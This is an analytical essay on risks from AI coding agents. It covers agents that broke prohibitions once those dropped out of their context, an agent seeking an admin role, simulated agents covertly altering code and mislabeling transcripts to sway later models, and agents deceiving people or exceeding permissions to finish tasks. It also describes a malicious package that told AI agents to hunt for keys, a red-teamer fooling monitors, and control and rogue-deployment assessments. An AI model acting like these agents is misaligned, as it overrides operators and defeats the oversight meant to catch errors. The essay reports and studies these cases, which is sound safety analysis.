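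In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five models from different developers through 1,800 simulated tasks in 16 kinds of work, such as managing email, moving data and repairing a failed software release. Every task was legitimate and had a permitted way to proceed. The researchers varied whether the agent could still see its prohibitions, whether a forbidden action was available, and whether the task was urgent. They counted a violation only if a forbidden action took effect in the simulation, not if the agent merely considered it.

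The table gives the share of runs with a violation when a forbidden action was available.

| Experiment | Prohibitions in view | Prohibitions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Six kinds of work | 9.3% | 55% |
| Ten other kinds, all urgent | 0% | 62% |
| Four of those ten, with a summary in both cases | 0% | 87% |

In one task, the operator told the agent to plan how to roll a service back to an earlier version, but not to carry out the plan without the release owner. The shortened summary included only the goal, a failed check and the fact that a direct rollback was available. With this summary, all five models carried out the rollback in every run, while none did when the summary kept the prohibition. Urgency had a much smaller effect, raising the violation rate in the first experiment from 49% to 61% among agents that had lost their prohibitions.

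Ying and colleagues removed the prohibitions on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary summaries omit them. Their calling the result a loss of control is also a little harsh. A new employee who found a note that the service was down and a rollback was ready might well start the rollback too. The 9.3% figure may be more troubling, because those agents could see the rule and broke it anyway. The paper's claim that restoring the prohibitions eliminates violations holds only for the ten later kinds of work.

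Ying and colleagues recommend that software preserve prohibitions separately from the rest of the agent's history. This should help, but an access control helps more, because an agent with a read-only connection can't use it to change data even if a summary of the history omits a prohibition.

### What would turn local accidents into a catastrophe?

Coding agents in ordinary companies could do catastrophic damage mainly if their failures were correlated, so that many companies had accidents at once. Suppose 10,000 companies use coding agents, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a serious accident that costs $200,000. If the accidents are independent, about ten companies have one each year, at a total cost of $2 million. If all the risk instead comes from one shared fault, with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of striking every company at once, the average yearly cost is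 the same, but a single incident costs $2 billion, twice the sum in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

Shared models are one possible source of correlation. If thousands of companies use the same model, it may write the same mistake into thousands of programs. Using different models may not help much, since all five in the rollback experiment did the same forbidden thing. But those models had received the same doctored summary, and their violation rates across the ten kinds of urgent work ranged from 30% to 92%, so they were far from identical. A shared mistake would also cause trouble everywhere on the same day only if it had a common trigger, such as a particular date, a faulty update to the model itself, or an attacker who noticed the pattern.

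An agent could do damage more directly through a widely used software package. Most programs contain packages that other people wrote, and many companies install new versions automatically. If an agent introduced a subtle fault into a popular package and the maintainers approved the change, the fault would reach everyone who updated. Attackers already use packages this way. @IT describes an attack through Nx, a tool for managing large collections of code, in which malicious code instructed AI agents on developers' machines to search for access tokens and keys. Companies can protect themselves from faulty updates by waiting a week or two before installing them, but waiting also leaves known security flaws unfixed.

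Critical infrastructure matters because some harm there is irreversible. If a hospital's program miscalculates a drug dose, restoring the program won't undo the harm to a patient who has already received ten times the right amount. Operators of such systems have strong reasons to test changes slowly and to keep physical safeguards that no program can switch off. Several of these defences would probably have to fail together for an accident to kill many people, as they do in the imaginary electricity grid of Marklund and colleagues.

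Code that nobody understands would make every other problem harder to fix. In *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests that this may be the most serious long-term problem with AI coding. His example is programs that end up with several copies of the same data, which causes faults that are hard to trace. If someone finds a fault six months after it was introduced, going back to the last sound version means discarding six months of work, so somebody has to understand the code well enough to repair it. Another agent might be able to explain the code, unless it makes the same mistake as the agent that wrote it.

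The best argument against expecting a catastrophe from any of this is that the damage can be reversed. PocketOS lost its database and the backups stored with it, and still recovered everything. Delayed deletion, separate databases, staged releases and backups stored elsewhere are familiar remedies, and none of them requires solving AI alignment.

These remedies work best against the accidents that have received the most attention, such as the loss of a database, which is obvious within minutes. If an agent's change corrupted one record in a thousand, a company might not notice for months, and by then its backups would contain the corrupted records too. Users also vary in how carefully they restrict agents. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 5% of active users of its command-line version have written a rule that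 allows any command.

A billion-dollar accident through a shared package or cloud service therefore seems plausible, although the accidents so far have been much smaller. Mass casualties would require an infrastructure failure that also got past the infrastructure's other safeguards. It is hard to see how such an accident could cause human extinction, because survivors could switch off the faulty software and it would not act to prevent this.

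### Unreliable systems and uncontrollable ones

Marcus thinks these accidents are a warning about AI safety. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had relied partly on the written instructions that companies give their models, and found that these instructions were "advisory, not enforcing". Marcus concludes that coding agents, and most generative AI, cannot reliably follow rules, and that companies are deploying them much too fast. He writes that a user lost data in this case, but that eventually "people will lose lives".

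Unlike Carlsmith's argument, Marcus's doesn't require AI to have strategic awareness or lasting goals. Marcus worries about people using and trusting systems that don't understand what they're asked to do.

The Replit deletion looks more like ordinary error than misalignment, since a more competent agent would probably have realised that recreating the tables would destroy live records. More competent models should therefore reduce the danger Marcus describes, at least until people respond by giving them more authority.

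Marcus goes too far when he says that a system that can't follow its own rules can't be trusted at all. People break rules too, and companies cope by limiting what each employee can access. He himself accepts that skilled programmers can use coding agents well if they supervise them carefully. But he is right that a written instruction doesn't prevent an agent from breaking it, and the accidents at Replit and PocketOS support him.

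Some incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic reports that an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and that its checker stopped Claude when it tried to grant a role with full administrative control. This could be read as power-seeking, since the role gave far more access than the task required. But a careless engineer might choose the same role because it is sure to work, and we can't tell from a single incident which explanation is right.

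Limiting permissions helps in either case, but some other remedies depend on the agent not working against them. A 48-hour delay on deletions gives a company time to notice a mistake, but it would be less useful against an agent that knew about the delay and could hide the deletion until the delay ended.

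## Does automated programming speed up AI development itself?

A coding agent at an AI company may be writing software that goes into the next model, so its work could bring more capable AI sooner. By contrast, when an agent damages a shop's database, the harm usually stays with the shop and its customers. AI is probably already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of its own use of AI. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and a doubled pace falls far short of the runaway process that some researchers fear.

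### The feedback argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement.

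Good's process begins with a machine that is already better than any person. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a version that begins earlier, with AI that only takes over a large share of a company's coding and experiments.

There is also a force in the other direction, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ask when the extra help would outweigh the extra difficulty. They consider a world in which AI systems do all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. Their condition depends on three quantities:

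- S, the level of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers.
- E, all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far.
- r, the number of times S doubles when E doubles once.

Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now available to supply it, so

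time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months, so progress slows even though machines are doing all the research. Acceleration sustains itself only if r is greater than 1.

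An r that stayed at 2 would produce infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years. That is impossible, so r would eventually have to fall, as good ideas ran out or the software neared the limit of what the chips could do. The condition can therefore be used to test whether an explosion would start, but it is a poor guide to how far it would go.

### Why ten times faster coding is not ten times faster research

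People still do a large part of AI research, and faster coding helps only with the part that is coding. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time on it and an agent makes it ten times faster. A project that took 100 hours now takes 60 hours of other work and 4 hours of coding, so her research goes

1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56 times faster.

Even if coding took no time, her research would go only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times faster. Once coding is ten times faster, speeding it up further helps very little. Giving AI a larger share of the work helps far more. If agents made 80% of her work ten times faster, her research would go about 3.6 times faster.

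Running experiments is another bottleneck. An agent may write the code for fifty experiments in an afternoon, but the company still needs enough chips to run them.

The calculation assumes that every result takes the same mix of coding and other work, but researchers might change that mix if code became much easier to produce. For example, a team that might otherwise argue for a week about whether an idea is worth testing could just test it.

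Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a figure from Anthropic to estimate how much automated programming speeds up AI development. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, but he finds the increase too large to dismiss.

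The eightfold rise in code suggests that researchers are using code in place of other work, unless the code has become less valuable. If every result needed a fixed amount of code, a researcher who had spent half her time coding could at most double her results by spending all her time on the rest of her job, and she would then need only twice as much code.

Economists often describe such substitution with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which raises each input to a power and then multiplies them together. If the power is 0.4 for code and 0.6 for other work, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as many results. Kwa tried several standard models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

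Kwa assumes that each line is as good as the code people wrote before 2025, and no wordier. This is generous, since an agent can easily produce three hundred lines where a careful programmer would write a hundred. Extra code may also go into ideas that lead nowhere. A comment published with his note describes people who can test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often. Kwa says that colleagues at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

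Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI is not a reliable way to measure the speedup. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial doesn't show how useful present agents are, but it still gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) also found that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions about such gains accurately.

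Anthropic's staff surveys have the same weakness. After the company reported that Mythos had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the survey question was and how long employees spent answering it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better test is whether the models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic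 gave METR free use of its models for the work.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate.

| Calculation | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
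| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses give figures as low as 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

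The estimate also depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is convinced that the acceleration is real, but he accepts that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress, with Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate.

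METR credits AI partly by process of elimination. It is confident that Anthropic did not start increasing its training compute faster. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez says hiring, new data and a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI.

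That 80% covers all uses of AI. Programming is an important one, but researchers also use AI to plan experiments and interpret results. People still direct the work, and staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR concluded that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and METR thinks autonomous work may soon matter more. But Anthropic does not yet have AI that builds its own successor without people.

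### How far to trust the estimate

METR gives several reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress on those may be faster than on vaguer work, such as deciding which research question is worth a year of effort. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth look like acceleration. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

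On the other side, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently, and it notes that the index has sometimes understated how much models' practical effects were growing. Its staff disagreed about how to combine the evidence, although most of those who worked on the project settled on a figure of about two.

The most serious problem is secrecy. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

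Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. This concern is reasonable, but also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Because of the secrecy, readers can check METR's claim that there was a speed-up more easily than its claim that AI caused most of it. The published evidence for the speed-up includes a benchmark trend with stated margins of error. For the claim about AI's role, readers have little except the judgement of METR, a competent group that saw the data. That judgement is much stronger evidence than a company's word about its own progress, and it would be stronger still if a second group reached the same conclusion or if METR found the same pattern at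 another company.

### A disputed threshold

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because of later evidence, but thought that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. The company had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up a great deal before AI could do all of it. METR's later findings at Anthropic fit that possibility well.

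Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, now explicitly covers this possibility. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a model able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would meet the policy's threshold. So would progress at twice the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI, provided it is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the gain and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

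In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

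A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so METR had good reason to complain that "about two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

In September, Anthropic still did not claim a doubling. Its document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. On 2 November, the company warned prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. A week later, its document for Mythos 5.2 stated that the model did not appear to have met it, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from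 future models and its overall rate of progress.

The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the determination adds little independent support to METR's measurement because it depends on forecasts, some of which Anthropic has kept private. Zinner also notes that the company did not name the models it had in mind or give a date.

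Anthropic has a good reason to take expectations into account, because its precautions would come late if it waited for proof. Benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and the company told investors that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

### Would a doubling turn into an explosion?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks the finding is more alarming than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress.

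Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more computing power. If each used to supply half the progress, and the contribution from computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. With other plausible shares, the multiple is closer to 2.5, and she allows for anything from two to three.

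Better software, in turn, comes from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine (3²) times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that after several months of this, AI has to make researchers about ten times as fast.

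She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls, which was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

By Cotra's reasoning, faster programming alone would achieve little. The researcher who codes ten times faster gets 1.56 times as much done. Software would then improve 1.25 times as fast (the square root of 1.56), and if software supplies half the progress, the total would rise by only about 12%. If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must be helping with most of what researchers do. A sceptic might find it hard to believe that researchers work ten times faster with AI that cannot yet make the most important contributions by itself, and so suspect that the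 doubling is smaller than it looks or has other causes.

Cotra thinks that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz makes a similar extrapolation, and both recognise that it might fail. METR looked for obstacles over the next 12 months, including shortages of data, computing power and new ideas, and found no significant ones. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the project, and it is not confident that it found them all.

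The measurements so far can't show whether an explosion will happen. METR found that the line of benchmark scores became steeper around October 2025. That could be the start of an explosion or a single step up to a faster, steady pace, and the two could be told apart only if the line kept getting steeper. The 1.9 figure compares two rates of progress at a company where people still direct the research and the supply of chips is growing. It is therefore not an estimate of Eth and Davidson's r, and it doesn't show what would happen if AI did all the work with a fixed supply of chips.

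Forecasters' recent record is still a reason not to be sure that little will happen. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The range that METR now finds unsurprising starts at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

### What speed adds to the danger

Faster progress is not in itself a catastrophe. METR distinguishes the two in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but thinks the models might have crossed the company's threshold. If AI systems did what people wanted and nobody could misuse them, getting better ones sooner would mostly be good.

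The argument for catastrophe needs two further claims. One is that something will be wrong with the systems or how people use them, such as misalignment or a model that helps attackers more than defenders. The other is that work on finding and correcting the problem will speed up less than work on AI capabilities.

Suppose a new generation of models arrives every 12 months, and people need eight months to test it, correct its faults and repair the software it could attack. If AI doubles the pace of development, the next generation arrives after six months, two months before they finish. But if AI also doubles the speed of their work, they finish in four months and are about as well prepared as before.

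Much safety work is programming, so some of it should speed up, but agents may help less with judging whether a model that behaves well in training would still behave well if it had more power. Other safety work depends on institutions such as parliaments, which may take years to pass a law. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and Anthropic finished training about two new models in roughly that time.

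Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. McCandlish says the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. Doubling that pace would matter little if the underlying risk is tiny, but it would halve the time available to detect misalignment, which could matter enormously if misalignment is likely and hard to detect. The loop would also be more dangerous if the agents doing the research were themselves misaligned, because they could influence the aims of the models they helped to build.

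Faster AI development could cause trouble even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, with potentially enormous consequences for national security. A government or company that achieved this speedup first might gain a large advantage over its rivals before they could respond.

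Nearly all of this effect comes from the coding agents that AI companies use themselves. An agent that repairs a shop's payment form contributes to the next model only through the shop's subscription, which helps fund its development.

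## Can AI companies keep control when agents write and review their code?

AI companies could probably keep control of their agents in early 2026. METR found that a company's agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. Companies have since started using more capable models, and other AI systems check most of what those models do. Nobody has published a test of how often the automated monitors and human reviewers both miss something serious, so outsiders can't tell how far companies are from losing control.

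### Code that shapes the next model

When an agent breaks a shop's payment form, customers complain. An agent at an AI company may work on the program that filters a new model's training data, the tests that score the model's answers, or the software that monitors other agents. Mistakes in this code can change how a later model behaves or what its developers believe about it.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a test of whether a new model lies about its work. The agent removes the slowest cases, which catch most of the lies. The test now takes a tenth of the time, and the new model passes. No service goes down, so the company may use the model for months without learning that it passed a much easier test. The change in the code would be the same whether the agent made an honest mistake, took a shortcut to finish its task, or deliberately helped the new model pass.

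Some of the models that do this work are stronger than any Anthropic sells. The company's August 2026 risk report introduced an internal "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it.

### From writing code to making decisions

In November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) set out how this could lead to a loss of control. The paper, mainly by researchers at Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of a company's AI research to its own agents. It divides this work into execution, review and decisions.

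| Work | What companies have reported | What Pistillo and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as writing research code | Claude wrote over 90% of the code merged at Anthropic; OpenAI's researchers used 5.7 days of agent work per day of human work | Agents will soon do all of it |
| Review of agents' work | Automated monitors do most of it, and people read a small selection | People will approve work they haven't examined, or pass more of the review to AI |
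| Decisions | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and engineering, up from under 1% in February; people still make the major go/no-go decisions | Agents will choose research directions, then approve training runs and releases |

They add that companies expect to have no humans left in the loop by sometime in 2027 or 2028. Those dates come from OpenAI's account of its plans and a newsletter by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, so they are targets and forecasts by people with a stake in the outcome.

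Companies are under pressure to keep reducing human involvement because waiting for people slows the work. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, which would be eight hours of a ten-hour session. Halving the wait would cut the session to six hours, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the rest would cut it to two hours, three times as fast as the six-hour session. Each reduction in human involvement therefore speeds up the work more than the one before, and a company that keeps people involved falls further behind a rival that doesn't. The 80% figure may exaggerate the gain, because someone who runs several sessions at once can leave most of them idle without delaying the research.

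The evidence that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Pistillo and colleagues treat the 26% as a sign of this, but on Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" a task when it does most of it from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. They acknowledge later that people still make the consequential decisions. A better example is an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction.

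Human approval may also be a weaker check than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. They don't report how often people chose that option without any prompting, so we can't tell how much the agent influenced the choice.

Pistillo and colleagues describe how this could lead to catastrophe through what they call a misalignment cycle. Companies cannot yet reliably train a model to pursue what they intend, and their tests for misalignment are becoming less dependable as models get better at recognising when they are being tested. Standard tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that its researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A company could therefore unknowingly use a misaligned agent to develop its next model. The agent could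 corrupt the training data or weaken the safety tests. If the next model were misaligned and more capable, it could do the same to its successor more skilfully.

An agent would do this on purpose only if its goals extended to what its successor was like. An agent whose only goal is a good score on today's task has no reason to, and there is still little direct evidence that training produces lasting goals. But in simulations published by Anthropic, agents covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial and high-stakes, so they show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary work.

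A milder version of the cycle can happen unintentionally. The agent that removed the slow test cases left the next model poorly tested. If that model learned to cheat because nobody caught it, it might write poor tests in turn. This seems more likely than deliberate sabotage, but also easier to stop, because an agent that wasn't trying to hide anything would not resist repairs to the tests.

### Fifty transcripts a week

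A transcript is the record of what an agent did in one session. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged ones, and people read about 50. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues work it out from the flags:

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

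100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week

People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions for review.

The 50 transcripts are the ones people read specifically to look for dangerous behaviour, but engineers also notice some of what their own agents do. In February, Anthropic listed this informal monitoring among its safeguards, along with separate checks on security and on proposed code changes.

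The ratio also doesn't give the chance of missing a serious case, because the 50 are not a random sample. Suppose that ten transcripts out of 50 million show an agent sabotaging a safety test. If people picked 50 at random, they would have about a one in 100,000 chance of reading any of the ten. But suppose the monitors flag 90% of such cases, the filters pass on 80% of those, and the readers recognise 90% of what reaches them. The chance of catching any one case is then

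0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

so the company misses about 35% of them. If the monitors flag only 10% of such cases, it misses about 93%. People read the same 50 transcripts in all of these examples.

Even the poor system would have slightly more than a 50% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts, if the attempts were independent. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. Attempts that fall in the same blind spot would not be independent, and a hundred of them might be no easier to catch than one.

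Outsiders know least about what happens after a monitor raises a flag. Only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, so a filter can discard a real problem that the monitor caught. Anthropic has said it did not extensively test the summarising and human review steps. Apollo has planted failures in real transcripts to test automated checkers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers.

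Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. This measurement would be far more informative than the share of transcripts that people read. It would probably still make oversight look slightly better than it is, since people and models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

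A company also has to act in time. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A large incident could produce more flags than people can read. At 50 a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to read, although a company could presumably go faster in an emergency.

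### Means, motive and opportunity

Pistillo and colleagues relied mostly on what companies chose to publish. METR had much better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave it private information about how they used and monitored their agents.

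METR asked whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, and divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

On the means to start a rogue deployment, METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent that programs well could build a rogue deployment fairly easily, but keeping it secret would require the skills at which agents were weak.

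Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An agent might therefore run extra copies of itself without permission to help with a difficult job, but it would have less reason to defend them once the job was over.

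The results on opportunity were mixed. Monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. Because the most advanced models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, METR concluded that they would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

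This is reassuring only while models need to write their reasoning down and a monitor reads it. If a future model could plan an evasion without writing it down, its position would be closer to the researcher's.

METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. It was judging what could have happened, not reporting that it had found a rogue deployment. Its conclusion about robustness also depends on someone becoming suspicious and actively investigating, in which case agents could not have hidden a large operation.

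METR's assessment covers only 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR expected agents to become able to run much more robust rogue deployments within months, and planned to repeat the assessment late in the year.

METR acknowledges the limits of the pilot. Any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. Companies could remove private information, and METR mentioned a removal only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither central nor solidly defensible, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. These limits make the report less useful for comparing how careful the companies are, but they aren't a reason to reject its main finding, which was itself unflattering to the companies.

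### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Anthropic has assessed the same danger itself since October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic made a fuller case for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026. Earlier models had given little reason to expect dangerous goals, and researchers who tried to produce a subtly misaligned model found it difficult. A pre-release assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals in Opus 4.6. Anthropic also argued that the model could not have undermined this assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough at complex tasks.

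METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy in March and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It disagreed most about the pre-release assessment, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

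METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to consider this, but a model that the company keeps to itself, such as Model 2, has no public record, and outsiders can't build one.

By August, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". In its document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Axios also quotes the August report as being less confident about Model 2 than earlier reports were about their models, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

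The August report lists eight routes to catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, persistent rogue deployment and undermining decisions in major governments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down as

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

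The argument depends heavily on the claim that current models probably can't misbehave without leaving signs in their reasoning or actions. If that is true, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't much of it.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance that severe misalignment exists and that safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of the harm. The expected loss is then 0.1% of that harm. If models can hide what they are doing, both percentages should be higher, because a clean record is less reassuring and the safeguards are less effective. At 5% and 80%, the expected loss is 4% of the harm, or forty times as much. Anthropic acknowledges that if its claim about hidden misbehaviour is wrong, many of its other claims would fail too.

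METR found that agents were poor at stealth, which gives the claim some independent support, though the finding concerns models from early in the year. Mowshowitz also thinks the claim is probably true for now and would rate the overall risk as low. But he objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model that was good at hiding might recognise.

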